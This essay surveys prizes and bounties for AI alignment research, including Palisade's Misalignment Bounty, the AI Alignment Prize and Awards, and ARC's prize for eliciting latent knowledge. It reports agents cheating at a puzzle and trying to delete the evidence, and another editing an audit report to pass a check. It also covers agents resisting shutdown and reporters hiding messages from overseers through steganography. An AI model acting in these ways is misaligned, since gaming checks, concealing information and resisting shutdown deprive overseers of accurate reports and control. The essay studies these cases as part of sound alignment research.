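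### A bounty for examples of AI misbehaviour

A funder can also offer money for examples instead of proofs. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, did this from 5 August to 9 September 2025. Palisade called the programme a bounty, but the programme worked more like a judged prize because Palisade chose the most compelling cases and several people could win.

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) lists eight criteria for entries. Palisade wanted new examples that would interest the public, that non-experts could recognize as threatening and that entrants could explain in two or three sentences. The scenario had to be plausible and within the abilities of current or near-future AI. The AI had to cause real harm or violate ethics, and do so without contrived prompting.

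Entrants sent in a prompt, a description and a self-contained software environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used a language model to search the logs for real misbehaviour, and had people review the examples. It received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, one with $1,000, three with $500 each and five with $250 each. The total was $3,750, or about $13 per submission.

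In the winning entry, the agent had to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving eight disks between three stacks, without writing a program to do it. It wrote one anyway, and when the game detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file.

One of the $500 winners shows how a solution can pass a check without being worth having. An agent had to audit a list of transactions and produce a report that passed a validation script. The script rejected the first report for finding too few anomalies, so the agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000. Because of a bug in the audit script, the report still gave a total of zero. The agent then changed the total to five by hand, and the report passed.

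Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could similarly keep refining a submission to Palisade until it met the criteria, which is different from finding unprompted misbehaviour. The logs from Palisade's runs wouldn't show how many prompts an entrant had tried. Palisade didn't test variations of the prompts itself, but it published the submissions so that others could.

Even so, this was fairly easy to specify. People can recognize many kinds of misbehaviour without a precise definition, and one run is enough to show that an agent sometimes misbehaves. Theorists often want to show something that no example can establish, such as that a system will never do something, or will do it less than once in a billion runs.

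### When the definition is part of the answer

Fefferman could state the Navier–Stokes problem in about two pages because mathematicians already agreed on the equations and on what a smooth solution is. Alignment theorists often lack such agreed definitions. For example, an honest model might be one that says only true things, or one that reports what it believes. The second definition requires defining what a neural network believes, and there is no generally accepted way to do that. A funder that picks a definition and offers a bounty for a theorem about it may get a correct proof about a property other than the one it cares about.

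A bounty for the off-switch theorem could have gone wrong in this way. A funder that wrote the original game into the bounty's terms in 2016 might have learned only in 2024 that the result can fail when each side has private information.

Mathematicians have also had trouble specifying a result before proving it. Euler's formula states that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, is two. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives two. A solid shaped like a picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives zero. Mathematicians had to decide whether the frame was a polyhedron while they were still working out which solids the formula applied to. The frame would have made a bounty for a proof covering "every polyhedron" impossible to win, even though the formula is true and useful for solids without holes.

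This problem may get worse as AI makes proofs easier to produce. A bounty for an exact theorem would then pay for the proof, which would be easier than choosing the right statement. Thousands of agents searching for any way to meet a stated goal may also be more likely to find a loophole in it than a few specialists who know what the funder meant. The Navier–Stokes case is only weak evidence for this, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa chose to work with an outside force before OpenAI's agents did.

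### Four ways to specify a result

The more tightly a funder specifies a result in advance, the less it leaves to the judges. But the funder then has to make the difficult judgements while writing the specification, when it knows least about the answer. The problem of estimating how often a neural network fails, when failures are too rare to count, can illustrate four kinds of specification, from loosest to tightest.

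A funder can let a panel choose the winner, as the AI Alignment Prize did from 2017. For example, it could offer $50,000 for the best new idea about estimating rare failures. Entrants could then propose a new definition, a theorem or an argument that researchers have been asking the wrong question. The panel can also reward a clear explanation and reject an entry that relies on a trick. But entrants have to guess what the judges will like, and two good panels might pick different winners.

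**Survival of known counterexamples.** The funder publishes existing methods, each with a case in which it fails. For example, a method might assume that a network's internal signals vary independently, and so miss a failure that happens only when two of them are high together. An entrant wins by proposing a method that handles all the published cases and for which the judges can't find a new counterexample. ARC used this kind of test in its 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge. The funder has to be able to recognize a failure, but doesn't need to know what a solution looks like. However, a method can win because the judges had too little time to attack it, and the funder has to decide in advance whether far-fetched cases count.

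A funder can ask for an exact theorem or algorithm, such as a proof or disproof of the claim that some algorithm, given the weights of a random network, can estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. The funder has to specify the distribution of the weights, the measure of error, and whether the result must hold for every network or only on average. ARC has offered bounties on mathematical questions of this type. An expert can check the answer, as can the proof assistant Lean if someone translates the statement correctly. However, a result about random networks, or one that holds only on average, may not cover the trained networks the funder cares about.

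A funder can rank entries by a **computed score**. It writes a program that runs each submitted estimator on a set of hidden networks and measures its error within a fixed time limit. Some alignment contests work this way. Nobody has to read a proof, so a thousand entries take little more work to judge than ten, and partial progress improves the score. But the funder has to make nearly every decision before the first entry arrives, including the size of the networks and the weight given to each error. An entrant can win by tuning an estimator to those networks without knowing why it works, and if the funder wants a method that also works on larger networks, it has to include them in the test.

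## Prizes judged by a panel

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two writers on the online forum LessWrong, launched the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 with $5,000 from Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) invited technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about aligning AI that is smarter than humans, but excluded work on the dangers of existing systems. Entrants could submit work of any length that they first published online while the contest was open. The organizers planned to judge entries "subjectively", and Christiano had the final say.

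The rules left unclear whether the prize was meant to reward professionals or attract newcomers. One reader asked whether to enter, since alignment was already their job, and an organizer said experts were welcome. Another wondered what chance an amateur would have against professionals.

### The four rounds

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Prizes | Promised minimum | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
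| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The first round went so well that the organizers tripled the prize money. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) lists Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, as the winner of the $5,000 first prize. His post was about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Garrabrant distinguished several ways this can happen. For example, a school that picks the pupil with the highest exam mark is partly selecting for luck, while a school that pays pupils for high marks encourages them to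 cheat. The two problems need different remedies, and both can arise when developers train an AI system on an imperfect measure of what they want.

Five other people won $2,000 each, including John Maxwell, who had no affiliation. The judges wrote that they "aren't fans" of his overall proposal but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing. A panel can reward the good part of a proposal it thinks is wrong, and it would be very hard to write a specification that did the same.

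In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on how a learning system can become misaligned. Garrabrant won again, receiving $4,000, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute won $3,000 for work on making sense of human values when they are under-defined. Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI, who had also won in the first round, received $2,000. The last $1,000 went to Alex Zhu, the only winner without an affiliation.

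Only 12 people entered the third round. Kosoy won $7,500 for an essay explaining her research agenda, which applies the mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Alexander Turner won $2,500 for two posts on how to stop an AI system from causing side effects. The round was partly retroactive because it accepted work posted since 1 January, more than three months before it opened.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open for more than five. They also limited each person to one entry, and received ten. They doubled the promised prize money. Turner won $7,500 for a new way of penalizing an AI's impact, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared another $7,500 for a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won $2,500 each.

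The LessWrong page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared eight of the 17 prizes, and those eight were worth $38,000.

### Why the prize ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev named the last winners and closed the prize in *Announcement*. They thought it had stimulated a lot of good work, but participation had fallen from round to round, and they didn't think it was worth continuing in that form.

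In the comments, one of the organizers said that the prize offered little money or prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He said prestige was the stronger incentive, but it would fall as the number of entries fell, and that would discourage more people from entering. He thought ten times the money might bring the numbers back, but mostly by attracting bad entries. He also admitted that it wasn't fun to run a project that had stopped growing, even for an important cause.

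The average payout per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth. At a pay rate of $8,000 a month, that covers a week's work instead of a day's. One commenter had doubted that entries would keep falling, because each remaining entrant would have a better chance of winning, but the higher average didn't bring people back. Entrants couldn't have known in advance, though, how few rivals they would have or that the organizers would double the money.

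The average payout may also have been a poor guide to what an amateur could expect to win. Another commenter guessed that about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on alignment tried the first round and then gave up, because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. The commenter had felt this way in the second round. If weaker entrants left and stronger ones stayed, the average payout would rise while a newcomer's chance of winning stayed close to zero. The organizers thought the early rounds had benefited from novelty, and the entry figures fit both explanations.

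Several readers wanted to know what the organizers had learned. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons within a month and asked people to remind him if he didn't. They reminded him several times. One of them eventually looked for the post, couldn't find it, and asked whether he had ever published it.

### Whether winners would have done the work anyway

The argument over counterfactual work, meaning work that would not have been done without the funding, began in the second round. Everitt and Hutter's paper was 67 pages long, and one commenter saw no point in rewarding a paper that was already under way and happened to come out during the contest if the goal was to stimulate counterfactual work.

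A reply that appears to come from Christiano gave two reasons for paying anyway. First, he wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work consistently have plenty of money, and withholding a prize from Everitt and Hutter would only have left the money with him. Second, a rule against rewarding work that would have happened without a prize would create bad incentives, because every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had made a difference, and nobody could easily check.

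Another commenter added that a prize can raise the prestige of useful work even if it didn't motivate the winners, as long as people trust the judges to reward usefulness. The original critic didn't want a formal rule either, because entrants would learn to satisfy it, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

After the fourth round, a commenter complained that the prize now rewarded the best alignment work of the past few months instead of prompting new work. Another counted 16 awards and could find no winner with a full-time project outside alignment, unless the winner had enough financial support to concentrate on alignment. He had not entered because he had a job and expected to need about a month to write something that could win.

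Turner's account doesn't fit this pattern. When he developed the idea that won in the third round, he was working on computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. He spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on the idea and thought about it on walks and in boring classes. He also used it in an application to an AI safety research centre and in a statistics project, so he had other reasons to work on it.

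Most of the winners already worked on alignment, but they might not have written the same things without the prize. Garrabrant, for example, had left his post about a fifth finished in a drafts folder for months. He thought he probably wouldn't have completed it without the prize, and he said that finishing it got him started on writing in public. In March 2018 he and a co-author turned part of it into a formal paper.

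Kosoy similarly said she probably wouldn't have written the essay on her research agenda without the prize, or would have written it much later, because she is reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. Looking back, she thought writing it was the right decision regardless of the prize. The essay later became the basis for another contest, in which the nonprofit ALTER offered $50,000, and possibly a research job, for the best substantial contribution to the same agenda by October 2023.

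Garrabrant and Kosoy were both already working on the ideas, and the prize got them to write them up for other people. This is useful in a small field, but it's different from producing a discovery. Their reports are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both had won money from the person they were thanking, and people who had ignored the prize had little reason to comment.

If four of the 17 winning entries would not have existed without the prize (four is an invented number), Christiano paid $15,000 for each of those four, or about two months of a researcher's time at $8,000 a month. That isn't obviously a bad price, but it leaves out the judges' time, which the organizers thought was the main cost.

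Other commenters thought the organizers had stopped too early. One argued that a prize should be expected to go to top researchers who would have done the work anyway for the first year or so, because promising people outside the field will only put in the effort to improve once they believe the money will keep coming. In this commenter's view, expecting newcomers to beat the best existing work within six months requires thinking both that alignment is quite easy and that many people have the ability to solve it. The commenter wanted funders to commit in advance to several rounds, so that a person could start a six-month line of thought and expect a reward at the end.

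The Alignment Prize never made such a commitment, since the organizers announced each round separately. When they stopped, one person had just missed the last deadline and was preparing an entry for the next round, and another had hoped to enter later in their PhD. Five years of twice-yearly rounds at $20,000 each would have cost $200,000, about a third of the average Alignment Project grant. Finding people willing to judge for that long would have been harder than funding the rounds.

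By the end of the discussion, the organizer who had proposed stopping had decided that a prize for the best work probably wasn't the best use of money. He wrote that beginners need gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might do more to bring them in. Someone pointed out that money wouldn't produce many more mentors, because most people able to mentor were already doing it.

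### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, a contest that opened in late 2022, described its main audience as people who had never done alignment research. Entrants began with a 500-word proposal on one of two problems. The organizers advertised up to $100,000 for a single exceptional entry but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy lists a $75,000 grant for the contest on the shutdown problem.

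Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the standard example, researchers train an agent to collect a coin that is always at the far end of a video game level. When they move the coin, the agent still jumps over the obstacles skilfully, but it runs to the end of the level and often ignores the coin. It has learned to reach the end, which earned the same reward during training. Contestants had to suggest how to prevent this, how to detect it, or where else it might happen.

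The shutdown problem is to build an AI system that lets people turn it off but is still useful. In the off-switch game, the robot leaves the switch alone because it isn't sure what its owner wants. An agent that is certain of its goal has no such reason, and it can't achieve much once it is turned off. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't easily fix this, because the agent resists shutdown if the reward is too small and tries to get itself shut down if the reward is too large. Nate Soares and colleagues described the problem in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, their word for an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Contestants could win by proposing a solution, defining the problem better or finding a new difficulty.

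### Criticism of the judges

The website named four judges: Soares, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, John Wentworth, and Lauro Langosco, a PhD student and first author of the paper on goal misgeneralization. One commenter found that the four had published one first-author paper between them at the top machine-learning conferences. He thought the judges were able, but that a machine-learning researcher outside the field would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and couldn't find one senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously.

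Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed. He expected the judging to be fair, but he thought the combination of a lot of money, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look "fishy" to established researchers. He was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he said partly avoided this problem by using more precise criteria and a more varied panel.

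The organizers replied that they had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about these particular problems, and that established researchers weren't the main audience. They agreed that precise criteria would be better, all else being equal, but thought researchers hadn't yet defined goal misgeneralization and corrigibility well enough to make such criteria possible.

A disagreement in the same comments supports them. Koen Holtman, who has published several papers on corrigibility, considered the technical side of the problem mostly solved. He listed papers with mathematical proofs, many of which use a method by Stuart Armstrong that makes an agent indifferent to being switched off. Other commenters objected that proofs about simplified agents don't show how to train a real system. If experts disagree about whether a problem is still open, a funder can't write exact criteria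 for solving it without taking a side.

The same disagreement is a reason to want a broader panel. Holtman blamed the 2015 corrigibility paper, whose first author, Soares, was a judge, for starting what he called the myth that the problem is extremely hard. Holtman worried that Soares and Wentworth believed alignment needed a scientific revolution and might undervalue more modest proposals. The two largest prizes for the shutdown problem went to results about why it is hard, and Soares wrote the judge's comment on both, though they may simply have been the best entries.

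A reader found that the official rules contradicted the website on the word limit, the deadline and who would judge. The organizers had posted an old version by mistake and replaced it. They later extended the deadline by two months, to May 2023.

### What the Awards paid for

The contest received 118 submissions. Four junior judges, including Langosco, handled the first round, and Soares, Ngo and Wentworth handled the second. AI Alignment Awards gave seven final prizes totalling $61,000. They ranged from $5,000 to $16,000, far short of $100,000. It also reported five honorable mentions of $1,000 each, although its list of mentions has six people on it.

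Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short impossibility proof about agents meant not to care whether people shut them down. He started from two reasonable conditions. First, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one worth more on average. Second, if one action is worth more than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer that action, because otherwise it would be giving up value to change its chance of being shut down.

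The conditions look compatible, but they conflict. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown, so the agent should prefer A, which has the higher average. It should prefer B to C, because B is worth more whether or not shutdown happens. By the same reasoning, it should prefer C to D and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever action the agent picks, it would rather have picked another.

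Soares expected the result to help test other proposals, because each must break one of the two conditions and one can ask its author which. Like the off-switch theorem, Snyder's theorem would have been a poor fit for a bounty, since most of his contribution was finding the right two conditions.

The judges also rewarded entries that showed understanding but offered no working solution. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical account of why systems come to pursue something that usually leads to the intended goal instead of the goal itself, as humans love their children instead of trying to maximize their number of descendants. Wentworth didn't find the proposal promising, and noted that Ruthenis didn't either, but he thought it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for the idea that an AI could predict people's preferences by learning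 how some of their values serve others. Wentworth said the idea was new to him but had little technical development.

One winning entry had almost nothing to do with beginners. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other language models. They had generated 154 datasets, paid workers to check them, and found, among other things, that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. They are unlikely to have taken on a project of this size for a chance at $6,000. Perez took no share of the money because he had advised the contest.

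### What became of the largest prize

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, won the $16,000 prize. He proved two theorems that suggest the shutdown problem is hard even for agents that meet fairly weak rationality conditions, and proposed a way around them.

The basic difficulty is that an agent that values carrying on more than shutting down has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button, and that it could reduce the chance to 10% by interfering. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth nothing, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and interfering is worth 9. An agent that values shutdown more than carrying on will try to have the button pressed. An agent that values the two equally has no reason to do either, but the smallest change in either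 value would give it one.

Thornley's solution drops the assumption that an agent can always rank two options or call them equal. Someone who can't decide between a job in Paris and a job in Tokyo may still be undecided after the Paris employer adds $100 to the salary. If she had valued the jobs exactly equally, the $100 would have settled it. Thornley wants agents to be undecided in this way between earlier and later shutdown, so that a small advantage to staying on doesn't give them a reason to interfere with being shut down. To train them, he suggested putting an agent in the same situation many times and rewarding it for choosing earlier and later shutdown equally often.

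He admitted that the training method was speculative and that an agent might lose this indecision as it became more capable. Soares wanted the entry to be much more concise but called it "a great start".

Thornley kept working on the problem. He published the theorems, along with a third, in *Philosophical Studies* as *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024). He explained the solution in a separate essay with the same main title, which he described as shorter than his contest entry. He and four co-authors then tested the training idea on simple simulated agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which introduces a method for testing whether AI agents resist shutdown, cites that work and two of his other papers.

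Thorstad (2026) also criticizes the theorems in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He accepts most of Thornley's assumptions for the sake of argument but questions one, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button and not about whether it has tampered. His example is his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make AI systems perform considerably worse, so people should first find out how much systems resist shutdown.

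A $16,000 prize that helps to start several years of research and a published dispute looks like very good value. The publications don't show how much of this Thornley would have done without the contest. But he did come from a philosophy institute rather than an alignment organization, which is the kind of entrant the organizers were hoping for.

### Paying for everything above a threshold

One commenter on the Alignment Prize suggested splitting it in two. One would be a conventional prize to raise the field's prestige. The other would have no deadline and would pay as soon as any entry met a certain standard, which the judges could adjust to suit the budget and the quality of the work.

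Entrants to the second prize would no longer compete directly with each other, because everyone whose work was good enough would be paid. Researchers would therefore have less reason to hide partial results from their rivals, and newcomers could win without outdoing Garrabrant. But the judges would have to decide whether each entry was good enough instead of just picking the best one, and the funder couldn't raise the standard suddenly without losing researchers' trust.

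The commenter also wanted to subtract any salary, grant or other prize that the winner had already received for the same work. If a post deserved $7,500, a student who wrote it in her spare time would get the full amount, while an employee who wrote it during two weeks of work at $8,000 a month would get about $3,500. This directs money to the people who need it without asking anyone what they would have done otherwise. But the judges would have to find out how long the work took and who paid for it, and salaried researchers such as Kosoy would have less reason to write anything up.

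Someone in the same discussion suggested that prizes might start to work properly once a productive researcher could live on them. To earn $8,000 a month, a researcher would need to win about thirteen $7,500 prizes a year. The Alignment Prize paid out a total of $60,000 over 14 months, which wouldn't have supported one researcher at that rate.

### Nominations

A funder could also let people nominate other people's work. A yearly prize for clear explanations, named after the online machine-learning journal Distill, worked this way. Anyone could email the committee to nominate work from earlier years, except their own.

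Nominations spare researchers the work of entering and much of the embarrassment of losing. They also reach people who don't realize that their work qualifies. After the first round of the Alignment Prize, one reader said they might have entered if they had realized that a blog post could count. But well-connected researchers may receive most of the nominations, so the judges would still need to look for good work by people with few contacts in the field.

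### Retroactive funding and impact certificates

Nominations are most useful when a funder is willing to pay for work that already exists. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners of its AI Worldviews Contest, an essay contest with first prizes of $50,000, it separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament the institute had already run, in which forecasters and experts debated existential risks. The tournament fell outside the contest's rules, but Open Philanthropy considered it the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

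This was a forecasting project rather than alignment theory, and the recipient was already well funded. Open Philanthropy had recommended grants of $6.3 million for its future research. The award still shows one advantage of paying afterwards, since the funder could reward a forecasting tournament without having thought of one when it wrote the rules of an essay contest. But a prize comes too late to cover a student's living costs while she does the work.

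Impact certificates are meant to solve that problem by bringing in investors. A researcher issues a certificate for a project and sells it to an investor, who hopes that a funder will buy it later if the project turns out to be useful. The certificate gives its owner the right to be paid if a funder decides to reward the result, but no control over the result itself.

Suppose the researcher needs $24,000 to work on a problem for three months. An investor thinks there is a 60% chance that a funder will eventually pay $50,000 for the result, so he puts the certificate's expected value at $30,000. He buys it for $24,000 and the researcher can start work. If the project fails, the investor loses the money instead of the researcher. An investor with certificates in twenty projects can bear that risk much more easily than a student.

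The investor has to believe that a funder will still be buying certificates in a few years and will judge the work roughly as he does. Small prizes that might stop after any round wouldn't give him much confidence. He would also need to understand alignment theory well enough to guess which projects will succeed, and most people who can do that already judge grants and prizes.

Certificates may also encourage harmful projects. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of producing something worth $100,000 and a 50% chance of causing $150,000 of harm, perhaps because the result helps someone build a more dangerous system. On average it does $25,000 more harm than good. But a certificate can't be worth less than zero, so an investor would expect it to bring in $50,000 on average and would be willing to pay $30,000 for it. A funder could try to prevent this by promising not to buy certificates for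 any project that looked too risky at the start, even if it turned out well, but it would have to keep that promise after seeing a result it wanted to reward.

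## The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report truthfully what it knows, even when people can't check its answers. A proposal won if it survived known counterexamples.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to keep thieves out. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to videos people would approve of.

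Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. Suppose one plan keeps a thief out, while another lets him take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would rate them equally. But the predictor can't reliably predict the second video unless something in its calculations represents the picture, and that representation is its latent knowledge.

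To extract this knowledge, the developers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully when they don't.

The difficulty is that two very different reporters would give the same answers in training. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. But when the thief leaves a convincing picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

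Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If, for example, people label 1,000 videos and get three wrong, the direct translator matches 997 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

Rewarding the simpler reporter doesn't reliably help. If the predictor stores the diamond's position as three numbers, translating them is easy. But Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, describes a predictor that represents the world as individual atoms. Finding the diamond among them could be harder than imitating a person, in which case rewarding simplicity would select the simulator.

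More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible but don't want to depend on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They also want a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the system without it, because developers would otherwise be tempted to leave it out.

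### Builders and breakers

ARC's researchers worked on ELK by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which the training could produce a bad reporter. The builder can object that this world contradicts itself, or that training would produce the honest reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

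In one early round, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened and labels the videos correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observers will get some of them wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter could imitate a much more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, but it would still miss a trick that relied on physics people don't understand.

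The breaker only has to show that such a world is possible, not that it is likely. But the reporter's answer has to be clearly wrong, and the system has to understand the question and know the right answer. A dispute over whether a chipped diamond is still the same diamond wouldn't count.

Christiano and colleagues were this strict partly because they feared that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might fail soon after the systems gain that ability, leaving little time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, since researchers can test an idea on paper in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment.

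### How a proposal won

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a world that make ELK hard. For example, the honest translation may be arbitrarily complicated, the system may be able to predict what people will believe before it works out the truth, and a thief's tampering may leave no trace that people could ever find. A proposal had to either work in a world with all nine features or include an argument that some were impossible or couldn't occur together.

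The judges then played the breaker. If a counterexample on the list was enough to defeat the proposal, it didn't qualify. If they had to add something new about the world, it won at least $5,000, even if they then went on to break it. The amounts depended on what they found:

| What the judges found | Payment |
|---|---|
| A listed counterexample defeats the proposal | Nothing, though some of the better ones later received $1,000 |
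| Only a new counterexample defeats it | $5,000 |
| The idea is promising but familiar to ARC, or the entry clarifies the problem or supplies a new counterexample | Between $5,000 and $50,000 |
| ARC hadn't considered the idea, and it is promising enough or takes a new idea to break | $50,000 |

ARC could therefore pay dozens of people without anyone solving ELK. A bounty for a full solution might have gone unclaimed for years, but this test let ARC pay for ideas that only forced the breaker to make another pessimistic assumption.

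Each new counterexample also made the prize harder to win. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea, credit them and add a counterexample that all later entries had to survive. It had already done something similar with proposals from before the contest, giving $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit, and adding the relevant counterexamples to the list. Entrants had a reason to hurry, because a proposal worth $5,000 could be worth nothing a week later.

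In other ways, the rules were better for entrants than those of most prizes. One person's success didn't reduce the money available to others, much as in the threshold prize that a commenter had suggested for the AI Alignment Prize. Entrants could also email a rough outline, and ARC would try to tell them whether it might qualify, so they were less likely to spend weeks on an idea that was already on the list. An early version of the rules allowed ARC to close the contest sooner than planned, and one reader wrote that they hesitated to start because it might end before they had submitted anything. ARC later set a deadline of 15 February.

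### From an idea to a second counterexample

The Alignment Research Center sorted about 90% of the entries into families and published the counterexamples that defeated them. One family of proposals would reward a reporter whose answers vary with what is happening inside the predictor, because a human simulator gives the same answer whether the camera shows the real diamond or a picture of it, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter could earn that reward without answering truthfully, by picking at random among the stories that fit the video.

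A better version rewards answers that are useful to a second AI. Suppose the second AI has to guess the predictor's internal state in two runs of the vault that produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief escapes in the other. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both runs, which doesn't help the second AI tell them apart. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second, so it seems to earn the reward by answering truthfully.

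The breaker replies that the reporter could use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. For example, it could answer "Yes" when the diamond is safe and "Yes, it is" when the thief has it. In both cases people would believe the diamond was safe, but the second AI could learn to tell the answers apart. With two phrasings for each of ten answers, the reporter could send any of 1,024 messages without ever telling people about the theft.

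Builders can repair this by allowing only short, fixed answers such as "yes" and "no". The reporter could still hide a message by making up answers to questions that people can't check, so some entrants also required its answers to be consistent with each other. For example, if the reporter claims that nobody entered the room, it can't also claim that somebody left through the window.

The breaker then needs a subtler trick. Many complete and consistent stories fit the same video, and the reporter could choose one whose details encode its message. ARC's simplest example uses details about the far side of the Moon, which don't affect anything else in the story. Excluding irrelevant questions would stop that, but a story about possible tampering has many relevant details that the video leaves open, including whether anyone tampered at all.

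ARC thought that some version of the first trick would almost always be available, so it gave at most a $1,000 honorable mention to proposals that the trick defeated. The second trick might take too much computation to be practical, so assuming that it was possible counted as a new pessimistic assumption. The repaired proposals therefore won prizes of at least $5,000, although they also ended with a counterexample.

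Another family of proposals relied on the idea that small changes in the world should usually cause small changes in the answers. For example, over a series of robberies, a thief might put up his screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports the theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. A direct translator's answers hardly change, so the builder could penalize sudden jumps in the answers.

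This works only if the predictor represents similar events in similar ways. If it describes the world in something like sentences, inserting "not" barely changes a description but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too, and the penalty could favour the simulator.

### What the rules left to the judges

A list of counterexamples gave entrants much more guidance than the AI Alignment Prize had, but the judges still had to decide which counterexamples were new. For some proposals, the counterexample differed from a listed one but had exactly the same structure, and ARC admitted that it was unclear whether these proposals should win. Most of them also contained other ideas that took more work to break, so the judges did not have to settle the question.

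ARC could also misread an entry. One entrant had proposed training a model in the opposite direction, to predict the predictor's internal state from a question and an answer. To answer a new question, the system would pick the answer that makes the actual internal state most likely. ARC grouped this with the proposals that steganography defeats. The entrant objected in the comments that hidden messages would not improve the model's score, which depends only on how well it predicts.

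After several replies, the person answering for ARC realized they had been looking at a different proposal by the same entrant. They agreed that the right one seemed more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, and sketched a different counterexample that they hadn't yet formalized. The mistake may have made little difference, since the entrant had already won a prize for something else and ARC didn't pay separately for each proposal. But the exchange took far longer than checking a formal proof by computer would, and ARC had 197 proposals to judge.

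The hardest judgments concerned far-fetched counterexamples. Some entrants wanted to detect a human simulator by checking whether another program could easily reuse its parts to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator might be scrambled too thoroughly for anyone to reuse. One of these entrants objected that the strongest known kind of scrambling takes enormous computing resources. In a 2017 test, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of output.

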